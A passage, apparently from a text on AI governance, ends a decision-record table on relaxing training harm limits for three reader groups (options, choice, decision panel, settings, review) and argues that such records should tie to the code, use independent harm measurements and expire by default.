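| Option 4: three separate streams | No harm to any group; the company must estimate the cost of writing three times as many answers |
| Choice and reason | Option 1 until separate streams are ready, because there is no evidence that a bad answer is less serious for one group than for another |
| Decided by | A panel of readers from all three groups and outsiders. The company supplied the figures and did not vote. B's members dissented. |
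| Settings | Relaxations fixed at 0.67 points each. Training stops if it cannot meet the loosened limits. |
| Review | After four months, or earlier if measured harm to any group exceeds 7 percent |

Without the row for settings, which links the decision to the code, an engineer could later change a cap or a cost and shift the harm to another group while the record stayed the same. The harms in the options are predictions, so the reviewers also need measured harms for each group, preferably from someone who does not depend on the company's own totals. The record should also state what happens if nobody carries out the review. If the 6 percent limits return automatically, the company has to stop or ask again, whereas a relaxation without an expiry date can become permanent because nobody revisits it.
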